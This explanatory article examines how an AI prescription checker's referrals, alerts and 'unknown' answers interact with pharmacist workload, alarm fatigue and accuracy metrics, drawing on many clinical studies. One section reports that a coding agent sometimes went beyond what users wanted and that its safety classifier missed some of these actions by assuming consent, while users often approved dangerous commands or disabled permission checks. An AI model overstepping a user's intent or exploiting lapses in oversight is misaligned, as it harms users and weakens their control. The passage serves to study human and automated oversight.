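Suppose one pharmacist at a time staffs the review desk, for ten hours a day. A single queue creates 23 hours of work a day, so the pharmacists can either review 100 of the 230 orders properly or spend an average of 2.6 minutes on each instead of 6. With separate routes, the work takes 8.25 hours, or 82.5% of the available time.

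That leaves 105 minutes, enough for 17 more reviews. If 25 of the 75 incomplete orders come back and still need a pharmacist, they add 150 minutes of work, and the desk falls 45 minutes further behind every day. The hospital should therefore measure how many orders return before it decides how many pharmacists it needs.

Even below full capacity, waits can be long, because orders arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory:

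average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average time per case.

Here ρ is the share of capacity in use, and c² measures how much the time per case varies. It is 0 if every case takes equally long. For 6-minute reviews with no variation, the formula gives these waits:

| Capacity in use | Average wait before review |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 minutes |
| 80% | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 57 minutes |
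| 99% | 5 hours |

If a manager plans for reviewers to be busy 100% of the time, the wait grows without limit. The pharmacy's separate routes, with their mix of 1-minute and 6-minute tasks, give an average wait of about 12 minutes.

A process with a shorter average task time can still have longer waits if its task times vary more. Bartolucci and Vivo compare manual tasks that take about an hour with AI-assisted tasks that take half an hour to check, but 15% of the AI-assisted tasks contain an error that the check misses and that creates extra work later. Including that work, the AI-assisted tasks average 51 minutes. If a new task arrives every two hours on average, the calculated average wait is 42 minutes for AI-assisted work and 33 for manual work, because an occasional long repair delays everything behind it. The AI-assisted process has the shorter wait only when more than about three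 tasks arrive every four hours.

AI assistance can help an overloaded team keep up only if it reduces the total time people spend, including on checks and repairs. With the same figures, a team with 100 working hours and 110 tasks a week would have to use AI assistance for at least 61% of the tasks. With 120 tasks, the team couldn't keep up even if it used AI assistance for all of them, because the work would take 102 hours.

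Bartolucci and Vivo also calculate how carefully a rational reviewer would check. A minute spent on one case delays all the others, so the busier the queue, the riskier a draft must look before it is worth checking. In one example, risky drafts become more common, the queue gets busier, and the threshold for checking rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%. A draft with a 25% chance of error would be checked in the quieter period but not in the busier one. These results come from mathematics and simulated examples, not from observing reviewers. The calculation doesn't depend on reviewers losing attention after many needless warnings, though that may also happen.

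The problem grows when software produces the cases. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that in networks of AI agents, human oversight may reach capacity before anyone can intervene.

A hospital can hire reviewers, send them fewer cases, or make each case quicker to review. An idea from chip manufacturing could help with the last of these. *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (Chu and Chung, 2026) describes a classifier for defects on silicon wafers. It names one defect if the pattern is clear, offers two candidates if the pattern lies between two defects known to look alike, and otherwise sends the wafer for full review. In the pharmacy, the AI might likewise report that either the dose is ten times too high or someone has mistyped the patient's weight. If that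 cut the review from 6 minutes to 2 for 20 of the 30 other unknown orders, it would save another 80 minutes a day. Chu and Chung tested their method on a public set of wafer images and estimated the savings from illustrative costs, so how much time it would save real engineers is still unknown.

### Referral when reviewers are busy or tired

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each referral, but a referral does more harm when the queue is long because it delays everyone behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes that delay in its model. The best policy in the model is still a threshold, but the threshold changes with the backlog and the time left in the working period.

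At the pharmacy's earlier referral cost of 5, the system refers orders with a risk between 5% and 75%. If a backlog raises that cost to 15, the system fills everything below 15% and blocks everything above 25%. It then fills an order with a 12% risk without a pharmacist's review and blocks Order A, which has a 30% risk. Before the backlog, it would have referred both to a pharmacist.

Order B would also be blocked if the system had only the order's score. But a shortage of pharmacists doesn't make a blood test more expensive, so a system that records what information is missing can still send B to the laboratory. Order C must not go through however long the queue is, even though its risk is only 2%, because the prescriber lacks authority and a backlog doesn't change that. A hospital can let the queue influence how much uncertainty it tolerates, but the queue shouldn't change its prohibitions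 or any rule that requires a pharmacist's review.

Saketos and colleagues also address a problem with learning from referrals. The system learns whether its answer was right only when an expert reviews the case. If a few lucky results lead it to overestimate its accuracy on one kind of case, it stops referring that kind and never receives the evidence that would correct the estimate. Their method therefore starts with a deliberately low estimate of its accuracy and refers more cases at first. They tested it on mathematical and medical questions answered by real language models, but they simulated the queue and assumed that the experts were always right. On the medical questions, taking the queue into account was essential for keeping costs low when the experts fell behind, but it made no difference when they kept up.

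The AI's accuracy can also change. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) proves for a mathematical model of such a system that it should refer fewer cases as the backlog grows and more when the AI becomes less reliable. These two rules may conflict, since an AI that makes more errors also creates more work for reviewers. Beyond a certain point, no threshold can both maintain the safety standard and keep the queue finite. The pharmacy's desk can handle 100 full reviews a day. If new drugs make the AI so unreliable that 120 orders a day need one, either some errors will be missed or the queue will grow, wherever the threshold is set. The hospital then needs more pharmacists or fewer orders.

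Reviewers can also become less accurate during a shift. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a referral system that counts the cases a reviewer has already handled. They assumed that accuracy rises briefly as the reviewer warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. In a session of 100 cases, one of their simulated reviewers starts at 90% accuracy, reaches 100% after five cases, and falls to about 85% after 38, on the way to a minimum of 70%.

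In one experiment, the AI sorted small photographs into 100 categories and was right 65% of the time. The simulated reviewers' accuracy peaked at 80% to 100% and eventually fell to 40% to 50%. Fresh reviewers were better than the AI and exhausted ones were worse, so it makes sense for the system to save reviewers for hard cases and give the AI more of the work later. On all four sets of images, the system was more accurate than methods that treat reviewers as equally good all day, whatever share of the cases the AI handled. Combining the AI and a reviewer also did better than either alone.

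No real reviewers took part, so the results show that knowing a fatigue curve is useful but don't show what a pharmacist's curve looks like. Zhang and colleagues based the curve's shape on psychological research and assumed no recovery within a session, which leaves out the effect of breaks. They also cite a radiologist who made a serious misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual number, but one case can't show how quickly accuracy falls. A hospital could estimate its own curve by adding orders with known answers to the queue at different hours.

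The system would also have to limit what the AI may take over. Late in a shift, the AI may well judge an order's risk better than a tired pharmacist. But if a rule requires a pharmacist to review that order, the system has to find a rested one or hold the order until morning, depending on how urgently the patient needs the drug.

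## How alarm fatigue responds to separate kinds of warning

Even a rested, unhurried pharmacist can miss a dangerous order if the last fifty warnings needed no action. Hospital staff call this decline in attention alarm fatigue. Separate labels for "unknown" and "forbidden" could reduce it by showing people which warnings need a response, but people could also start to ignore both kinds.

### Why people ignore warnings

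Suppose the pharmacy's software shows 200 warnings a day, and 8 of them concern an order that will harm the patient unless someone steps in. As before, a review costs 5 and a harmful order that goes through costs 100. Checking a warning therefore saves an average of

8/200 × 100 = 4,

which is less than the check costs. A pharmacist who dismisses every warning is making a reasonable choice on average, and eight patients a day come to harm.

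Now suppose the software sorts the same warnings into red and yellow.

| Warnings | Number | Real | Average saving per check | Cost per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsorted | 200 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Red | 40 | 7 | 17.5 | 5 |
| Yellow | 160 | 1 | 0.6 | 5 |

If the pharmacist checks only the red warnings, seven of the eight patients avoid harm. The total cost falls from 800 to 300, which is 200 for the checks and 100 for the missed order. Sorting helps here because red warnings are real far more often than yellow ones. If 4% of each colour were real, the colours would not help the pharmacist choose which warnings to check.

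A label can also help by making the response easier. If a warning names a missing kidney test, and the pharmacist can request the test with 1 unit of effort, responding is worthwhile when more than 1% of such warnings are real. A full review is worthwhile when more than 5% are real.

*Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the doctor was already dealing with the problem or it didn't matter for that patient. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers generally expect more alarms to cause more fatigue, but have not established the exact relationship or agreed on how to measure fatigue.

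### Alarms in intensive care

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five intensive care units in San Francisco. In 31 days, the monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 audible alarms per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

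Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. One patient, whose heartbeat produced a weak signal in most of the recordings, accounted for 45% of these alarms, so the rate for a typical patient may differ.

Even true alarms often needed no treatment. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal rhythm, and 3,352 of them were false. Another 334 were true but came from a patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Of the 168 other true alarms, only 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment in hospital, and all 12 were life-threatening. Nurses heard about 320 ventricular tachycardia alarms for each of these emergencies.

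The monitors already had separate alarms for danger to the patient and for measurement problems. A physiological alarm means the patient may be in trouble, for example because the heart rate is too low. A technical alarm means the monitor can't measure something properly, perhaps because an electrode has come loose. At this hospital, audible physiological alarms beeped and technical ones made a continuous foghorn sound. The units still had 187 audible alarms per bed per day, so different sounds are not enough to prevent alarm fatigue if the monitors raise too many alarms of either kind.

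A technical alarm can also be the more urgent one. When movement disturbs the heart signal, the monitor silently displays "Artifact" and keeps watching for abnormal rhythms. If the disturbance continues, it sounds the foghorn and stops watching for them. Until someone restores the signal, the patient could develop a fatal rhythm without setting off a rhythm alarm. A hospital that automatically ranks "unknown" below "danger" would rank this alarm too low.

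Some of the false alarms presented an unknown as a danger. The monitors recorded the heart's electrical activity through seven leads, each giving a different view of the same heartbeat. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, the heartbeat was visible in at least one lead, but the software did not use all seven. The label "heartbeat unclear" would have been more accurate for these alarms. Checking every lead would have been better still, because it would have prevented most of them.

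### Sorting drug alerts by severity

*Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* (Alshehri and Alanazi, 2023) surveyed 106 hospital pharmacists. 87.7% agreed that important alerts are ignored because there are so many alerts, and 94% wanted more information about the level of risk. Many hospitals try to provide this through tiering, which presents severe alerts differently from minor ones.

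*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts over a year at two American teaching hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Only one hospital tiered its alerts. Doctors there accepted 29% of moderately severe alerts, compared with 10% at the other hospital. They also accepted 100% of the most severe alerts, compared with 34%, but this is weaker evidence because it was largely the result of hard stops that doctors couldn't override. Even the difference for moderately severe alerts may have other causes, because the study used existing records and did not assign tiering at random.

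The Shanghai order checker has three levels of alert. For each level, Tang and colleagues measured how many of the flagged prescriptions the hospital never issued.

| Level | What the physician has to do | Prescriptions flagged | Not issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

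These percentages mainly reflect what the hospital required, so the 96.9% isn't evidence that physicians found mandatory alerts convincing. The levels also covered different problems. The rule about the children's nasal spray stopped 15,113 of the 40,877 prescriptions that were stopped in total. Most of those 15,113 must have been at the warning level, because the other two levels together stopped only 3,838.

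An alert's content may matter as well as its force. Across all levels, the hospital stopped 67.8% of the prescriptions flagged for a wrong dose or frequency, but only 1.7% of those flagged because the drug did not suit the diagnosis. This may be because a physician can correct a dose in seconds, while an objection to the choice of drug challenges the whole treatment. But the hospital may also have placed the two kinds of alert at different levels, and the figures don't show how much each explanation contributes.

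Even top-tier alerts become less effective if most of them are irrelevant. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, studied 38,409 alerts that a Belgian hospital's own experts had classed as "very severe". Doctors had to type a reason and confirm it with a password to override an alert, yet they overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and took no action on 96.8%, so most of those overrides appear to have been justified.

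Nearly half of these alerts concerned two blood thinners. The software raised an alert if doctors prescribed both within seven days, even when the patient had stopped one before starting the other. Among 8,159 overrides of this kind, pharmacists found 88 in which the patient was due to receive both drugs, and doctors accepted the pharmacists' advice in all 88 cases. The danger was real, but only in about one of every 93 overrides. Checking the dates more precisely would have removed most of the alerts, while making them harder to override would not have fixed the problem.

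### Contraindications with a password

When doctors at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan tried to prescribe two drugs that should not go together, an alert blocked the order until they phoned a pharmacist for a password, which changed every day. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, found 1,449 of these alerts in a year. After they merged repeated alerts for the same doctor, patient and pair of drugs, 170 remained. Doctors cancelled the order in 59 cases (34.7%) and overrode the alert in 111 (65.3%).

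Some of these pairs were absolute contraindications and others were relative, but the hospital showed the message "Contraindication!" and required a password for both. The study doesn't report the two kinds separately, so it can't show whether doctors respected absolute contraindications more than relative ones. It does show that doctors often went ahead after a phone call that gave them a chance to reconsider.

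The medical records showed no harm from the overridden combinations. But with only 111 cases, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 3%, since even at that rate there would be a 1 in 30 chance of seeing no harm. Doctors most often overrode the alert about combining two kinds of cholesterol drug. They overrode it 35 times and accepted it eight times, which suggests that they considered some of the combinations manageable.

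The hospital also asked doctors to choose a reason for each override from a list that included emergencies and adjusted doses. Nearly all of them chose "others". A reason field therefore doesn't guarantee useful reasons, and a pharmacy that wants to learn from its overrides has to check what people enter.

### A near-hard stop

A hard stop treats an order as forbidden. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a slightly weaker warning on orders that combine warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. This combination is usually a mistake because it makes bleeding much more likely. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom described it as one of the very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter.

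The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two medical centres to two groups. The control group kept the hospitals' existing procedure, which relied on pharmacists. In the other group, a "near-hard stop" blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers counted a response as "desired" if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the near-hard stop and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group.

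After six months, the university's review board ended the trial because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. None of the four came to harm. The board had originally rejected the study because it thought the block would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

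The measure of success could not have revealed the problem, because any order not re-entered within 10 minutes counted as "desired", whether a doctor had rightly abandoned it or a patient urgently needed it. At the control group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, so the near-hard stop led them to drop about 85 more. Whether the four delays were justified depends on how many of those 85 patients would otherwise have bled.

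The combination was a relative contraindication, meaning it was wrong for most patients but not all, and the near-hard stop treated it almost as an absolute one. Some patients need both drugs, including some with HIV, and about 300 a year at the university's hospitals were still receiving them after the trial. The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist phone the prescriber, which takes longer than a block but lets the pharmacist find out whether the patient is one of the exceptions.

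Such failures seem to be uncommon. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. Besides the Pennsylvania trial, it mentions a hospital where wound infections rose after an alert recommended shorter courses of preventive antibiotics for heart operations. That rule, too, may have been wrong for a minority of patients.

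### Missing results and abnormal results

The closest evidence from drug ordering on "unknown" and "dangerous" alerts comes from a clinic in Denver. Steele, Eisert and colleagues (2005), in *The Effect of Automated Alerts on Provider Ordering Behavior*, studied alerts for drugs that can harm the kidneys, liver or blood. One kind of alert appeared when the patient had not had the relevant laboratory test in the past six months ("unknown"), and another when the latest result was abnormal ("dangerous"). The software recorded alerts without displaying them for 17 weeks, then displayed them for 21 weeks.

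| Alert | Response measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test missing | Clinician ordered the test | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Result abnormal | Clinician dropped the drug order | 5.6% | 10.9% |

Each alert therefore prompted more of the response that fits it. A general rise in testing probably doesn't explain this, because when no alert appeared, clinicians ordered the relevant tests no more often than before (17.0% before and 16.2% after). But Steele and colleagues did not assign the alerts at random, so another change at the clinic could explain the result. They also had no group that saw one combined alert for both problems, so the study can't show that separate alerts work better.

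Clinicians responded much more to alerts about missing tests than to alerts about abnormal results. This may be because ordering a test takes a clinician little effort, while stopping a drug means finding another treatment. Another reason may be that the software flagged results even slightly outside the laboratory's normal range, whereas alerts about missing tests don't depend on such a threshold.

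The same distinction could have improved some of the "very severe" alerts in Belgium. Nearly a third of the "very severe" alerts concerned two drugs that can each lengthen the QTc interval, a measurement from a heart tracing that indicates the risk of a dangerous rhythm. The software didn't check the patient's QTc interval, so it gave the same alert whether the measurement was normal, too long or missing. Doctors often overrode the alert because they knew the interval was normal or were already monitoring it. Pharmacists stepped in after 3.7% of the overrides they reviewed, because the interval was too long or nobody had recorded it.

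A better checker would show no alert if a recent tracing was normal, warn of danger if the interval was too long, and request a tracing if there was none. The doctor would see fewer alerts, and each would call for a specific action.

### Permission prompts for a coding agent

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone does not prove inattention. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The difference suggests that people read plans more carefully, although they may also reject a plan because they prefer another design rather than because of safety.

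Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may be because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

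The classifier is the AI model that reviews actions in auto mode under its own tiers of rules. It blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. Testers approved 800 of the commands it blocked and blocked only six that it allowed.

The testers worked in an environment the vendor had set up for the study, so a destructive command could not damage anything of theirs. People may be more careful with their own projects and may therefore catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands there. But real users also look for ways to avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of them had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, much as hospital staff sometimes silence alarms permanently.

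Human review is still useful alongside the classifier. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions where the agent went beyond what the user wanted. In most of these cases, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, so interruptions were rare. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

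### Telling people that the AI does not know

The evidence for separate labels is indirect, because none of these studies compares separate "unknown" and "forbidden" labels with a single score. Most vary how severe a warning looks or how hard it is to override. The Denver clinic displayed different messages for missing and abnormal results, but had no combined message to compare them with. In Anthropic's study, every prompt was for the same kind of approval.

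Two experiments come closer, because they tested what people do when they learn that an AI has abstained. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The AI was too unsure to classify any of the 80 photographs used. With each photograph, participants saw no message, a message that the AI had deferred to them, the AI's uncertain prediction, or both the message and the prediction.

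Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message made people concentrate harder, but they didn't test this. Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy. When the AI was wrong and participants saw only its prediction, they were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues found a less welcome effect among 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). Each clinician treated nine invented patients with shortness of breath, based on real patients. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, or any combination of these, and each condition had its own treatment. The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Half of the clinicians saw all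 of the AI's predictions. For the other half, the AI withheld its wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

The table shows how clinicians did on the conditions for which the AI's predictions were wrong or withheld.

| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
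| Wrong predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding incorrect predictions stopped clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatments, but they still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though each of them had to confirm, before seeing their first patient with AI, that an abstention didn't mean this. Or the conditions with visible predictions may have come to mind more easily. The effect was much smaller among clinicians who had used such tools before, but the study was too small to establish that difference.

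The results of the two experiments are compatible if partial deferral is harder to interpret than complete deferral. In the Serengeti study, the AI either deferred on the whole photograph or gave a prediction for it. In the hospital study, it deferred on one condition while giving predictions for others. A prescription checker is more like the AI in the hospital study. If it reports "allergies: clear, interactions: clear, kidneys: not assessed", a busy pharmacist may read the last item as another "clear".

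A hospital could run the missing experiment by randomly assigning some pharmacists to see only the score on held orders and others to see both the score and the reason. The trial should last weeks, because fatigue takes time to develop. It should measure how often pharmacists take the right next step. It should also count how many patients wait for a drug they need, because the Pennsylvania researchers would have missed the harm of their block if they had counted only abandoned orders.

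### What each warning should contain

Until such a trial exists, the best guide is how existing warnings fail. When a monitor in the San Francisco units displayed "Lead I Fail", few nurses knew to check the electrodes on the right and left arms. Drew and colleagues recommend naming the faulty electrode. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* likewise cites evidence that tools work when they give a recommendation at the moment of decision. A pharmacy warning should therefore state the reason for the hold and one action the reader can take.

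| Situation | Message | Action requested |
|---|---|---|
| Order A, known risk | "This drug harms about 30 in 100 patients like this one. No available test would change that." | Choose another drug or a lower dose, or record why this patient needs it |
| Order B, test missing | "Nobody has measured this patient's kidney function. The dose may be unsafe." | Order the kidney test |
| Order C, no authority | "You are not authorised to order this drug." | Send the order to an authorised colleague |
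| Staff list offline | "The staff list is unavailable, so your authority is unconfirmed." | Phone a colleague who can countersign |
| Recalled drug | "The manufacturer has recalled this drug. Nobody here can override this block." | Choose another drug |

The message for order B leaves out the 30% score because a pharmacist who sees it may weigh it instead of ordering the test. The Serengeti study suggests that an uncertain prediction can mislead people more than it helps them. The message also says that the dose may be unsafe, because "not assessed" alone is easy to mistake for a sign that the dose is safe.

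The buttons on an alert also need clear labels. At Hokkaido, some doctors clicked "cancel" to dismiss an alert and later discovered that they had cancelled the order. The labels "Cancel this prescription" and "Phone the pharmacist for a password" would have been clearer.

The software should send each warning only to someone who can act on it. A prescriber can order the kidney test, but a pharmacist can only pass the warning on, which takes time away from a queue of prescriptions that may already be long. If the prescriber doesn't act within a set period, the warning should go to a pharmacist. That period should be shorter when the patient needs the drug urgently.

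People learn to ignore warnings that repeat after someone has dealt with them. One patient in San Francisco set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, largely because of an irregular heartbeat that lasted the whole stay and a heart rate that hovered around the alarm limit, and nobody had adjusted the settings. Drew and colleagues propose that the monitor should prompt staff to decide whether to keep such alarms on. The pharmacy could similarly silence a warning about order A after the prescriber has accepted the risk for that patient, and show it again if someone raises the dose or a new test result arrives.

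## Measuring accuracy and calibration when some answers are "unknown"

A hospital that measures the accuracy of its AI order checker has to decide how to count the orders the checker marked as unknown. This choice can change the reported sensitivity by 15 percentage points, even though the checker's answers are the same.

On the day described earlier, the pharmacy's AI checked 1,000 orders, flagged 125 as harmful, cleared 770 and marked 105 as unknown. Suppose the pharmacy later finds out which orders were really harmful.

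| AI's answer | Harmful orders | Safe orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Unknown | 15 | 90 | 105 |
| Cleared | 5 | 765 | 770 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

### Four ways to count the unknowns

| Unknown orders | Sensitivity | Specificity | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 80/85 = 94.1% | 765/810 = 94.4% | How accurate is the AI when it gives an answer? |
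| Counted as errors | 80/100 = 80% | 765/900 = 85% | How often does the AI reach the right answer unaided? |
| Counted as flagged | 95/100 = 95% | 765/900 = 85% | What happens if the pharmacy holds every unknown order? |
| Counted as cleared | 80/100 = 80% | 855/900 = 95% | What happens if the pharmacy fills every unknown order? |

A company selling the AI could truthfully advertise the first row. But if a hospital holds every unknown order, it will hold 135 safe orders a day, and the first row accounts for only 45 of them. If the hospital fills every unknown order instead, 20 harmful orders will go through rather than five.

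Shinkins and colleagues advise researchers to count inconclusive results according to how doctors will use the test. In the bladder cancer study mentioned earlier, leaving out the inconclusive CT scans would have given a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 100%, and 99% of positive results would have been correct. Doctors follow up inconclusive scans in the same way as positive ones, and counting them as positive lowers the specificity to 83% and the share of positive results that are correct to 58%.

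None of the four rows covers a pharmacy where a pharmacist decides the unknown orders. If the pharmacist judges 80% of them correctly, the AI and the pharmacist together stop 92 of the 100 harmful orders and fill 837 of the 900 safe ones, for a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 93%. The EQUATOR Network describes a "best-case scenario" that counts every indeterminate result as correct. Here, that would raise both figures to 95%, which the pharmacy could reach only if the pharmacist judged every unknown order correctly.

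### The 3 by 2 table and the intention-to-diagnose rule

The first table in this section is 3 by 2, with rows for the three possible results and columns for the two true states. The usual 2 by 2 table has no row for inconclusive results, so researchers have to leave them out or count them as positive or negative. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, recommend the 3 by 2 table because leaving out ambiguous cases may limit a study to patients who are clearly sick or clearly healthy.

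Simel and colleagues proposed putting every kind of inconclusive result in the middle row. Shinkins and colleagues would reserve that row for tests that worked but gave no clear answer, and would list failed tests separately with their causes. The pharmacy could also list separately the 75 unknown orders that lack a record, since they reflect how complete its records are more than how well the AI judges risk.

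The intention-to-diagnose rule includes everyone the doctors set out to diagnose in the calculation. An inconclusive result counts as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if not. For the pharmacy, this rule gives the 80% and 85% in the second row above.

Schütz (2013), in *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, measured how much the rule changes published results in studies of CT scans for narrowed heart arteries. This doctoral thesis is based on a 2012 article with Peter Schlattmann and Marc Dewey. The search found 120 suitable studies with 10,287 patients, but only 26, with 2,298 patients, reported enough detail for both kinds of table.

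| Pooled result | 2 by 2 table | 3 by 2 table, intention to diagnose |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98.2% | 92.7% |
| Area under the curve | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive result | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| Likelihood ratio of a negative result | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The area under the curve is the chance that the test ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The seemingly small drop in sensitivity roughly quadruples the share of sick patients without a correct positive result, from 1.8% to 7.3%.

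The rule also makes results depend on the equipment. In *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing*, a later analysis of heart scans, nearly half the patients were examined on older scanners. These produced most of the unreadable results, which lowered the reported accuracy. A hospital with newer scanners should expect fewer unreadable results.

### An objection to the rule

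Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, argue that the intention-to-diagnose rule makes tests look worse than they are. They simulated groups of studies of a test with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, in which a tenth of the results were missing at random. The rule underestimated both figures by 12–13%, while leaving out the missing results gave estimates within 0.3% of the true values. For the 26 heart CT studies, their preferred method gave a sensitivity of 98.0% and a specificity of 87.5%, compared with 91.7% and 76.2% under the rule.

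They correctly describe how well the test performs when it produces a result, provided that, among patients with the same true state, whether a result is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. This condition holds when a technician drops samples at random, but not when an AI marks an order as unknown because the order is hard to judge.

If the pharmacy's AI had to guess on its 105 unknown orders and got 60% of them right, its sensitivity would be 89% and its specificity 91%. Leaving the unknowns out overstates what the AI could do on all 1,000 orders, and counting them as errors understates it.

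The rule also makes a definite flag look less reliable than it is. Of the 125 flagged orders, 80 (64%) are harmful. If the 90 safe unknown orders count as false positives, this share falls to 80 out of 215, or 37%. A pharmacist who used the lower figure would badly underestimate the danger of a flagged order.

### A language model's inconclusive answers

*Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* (Soccio, Di Napoli and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers gave the model written descriptions of 300 masses in or near the ovaries and asked whether each was more likely benign or malignant. Every patient had surgery, so the correct answers came from laboratory examination of the tissue. The researchers classed a reply as inconclusive if it did not explicitly choose benign or malignant.

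GPT-5 gave 27 inconclusive replies. Its sensitivity was 72.3% and its specificity 74.5% when these were counted as errors, and 79.4% and 81.8% when they were left out.

The study also tested the Simple Rules, a checklist of ultrasound features that does not give an answer for every mass; an expert who examined the patients by ultrasound; and GPT-5 with a blood marker level added to each description. The table shows the share of masses each method classified correctly.

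| Method | No answer | Correct, no answer counted as an error | Correct, no answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Simple Rules | 74 | 66.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5, description only | 27 | 73.3% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5, with blood marker | 13 | 74.7% | 78.0% |

The Simple Rules rank last under one way of counting unknowns and first under the other. The two versions of GPT-5 also swap places, although the difference between them is small and could be due to chance. A buyer comparing two order checkers should therefore make sure both suppliers counted unknowns the same way.

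Even then, the comparison may not match how people would use the tools. A clinic could apply the Simple Rules to the 226 masses they cover and send the other 74 patients to an expert, but neither column shows how accurate that combination would be.

### What an unknown reveals about the case

In the pharmacy, 15 of the 105 unknown orders are harmful, or 14.3%, compared with 10% of all orders. An unknown order is therefore riskier than average, even though the AI did not judge it. Its likelihood ratio is

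(15/100) / (90/900) = 1.5,

compared with 16 for a flagged order and 0.06 for a cleared one.

This difference could be chance on a single day, because an average of 10 or 11 of the 105 unknown orders would be harmful if the label carried no information. If the same pattern continued for 20 days, 300 of 2,100 unknown orders would be harmful instead of the expected 210, which would be very unlikely by chance.

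If the pharmacy drops the unknown orders, the harmful share of the rest is 85 out of 895, or 9.5%, which underestimates how common harmful orders are. Ma and colleagues show that this bias arises whenever harmful and safe cases are missing at different rates. Sensitivity and specificity are also biased here, though not in every such case, because the AI answers "unknown" on the orders it would judge least accurately.

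Soccio and colleagues' results show that some "unknown" answers are more informative than others. Of the 74 masses that the Simple Rules could not classify, 51 (69%) were malignant, compared with 52% of all the masses, so such a result is mild evidence of cancer. Of GPT-5's 27 inconclusive replies, 14 (also 52%) concerned malignant masses, so those replies provided no information about the patient's risk.

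### What reporting standards ask for

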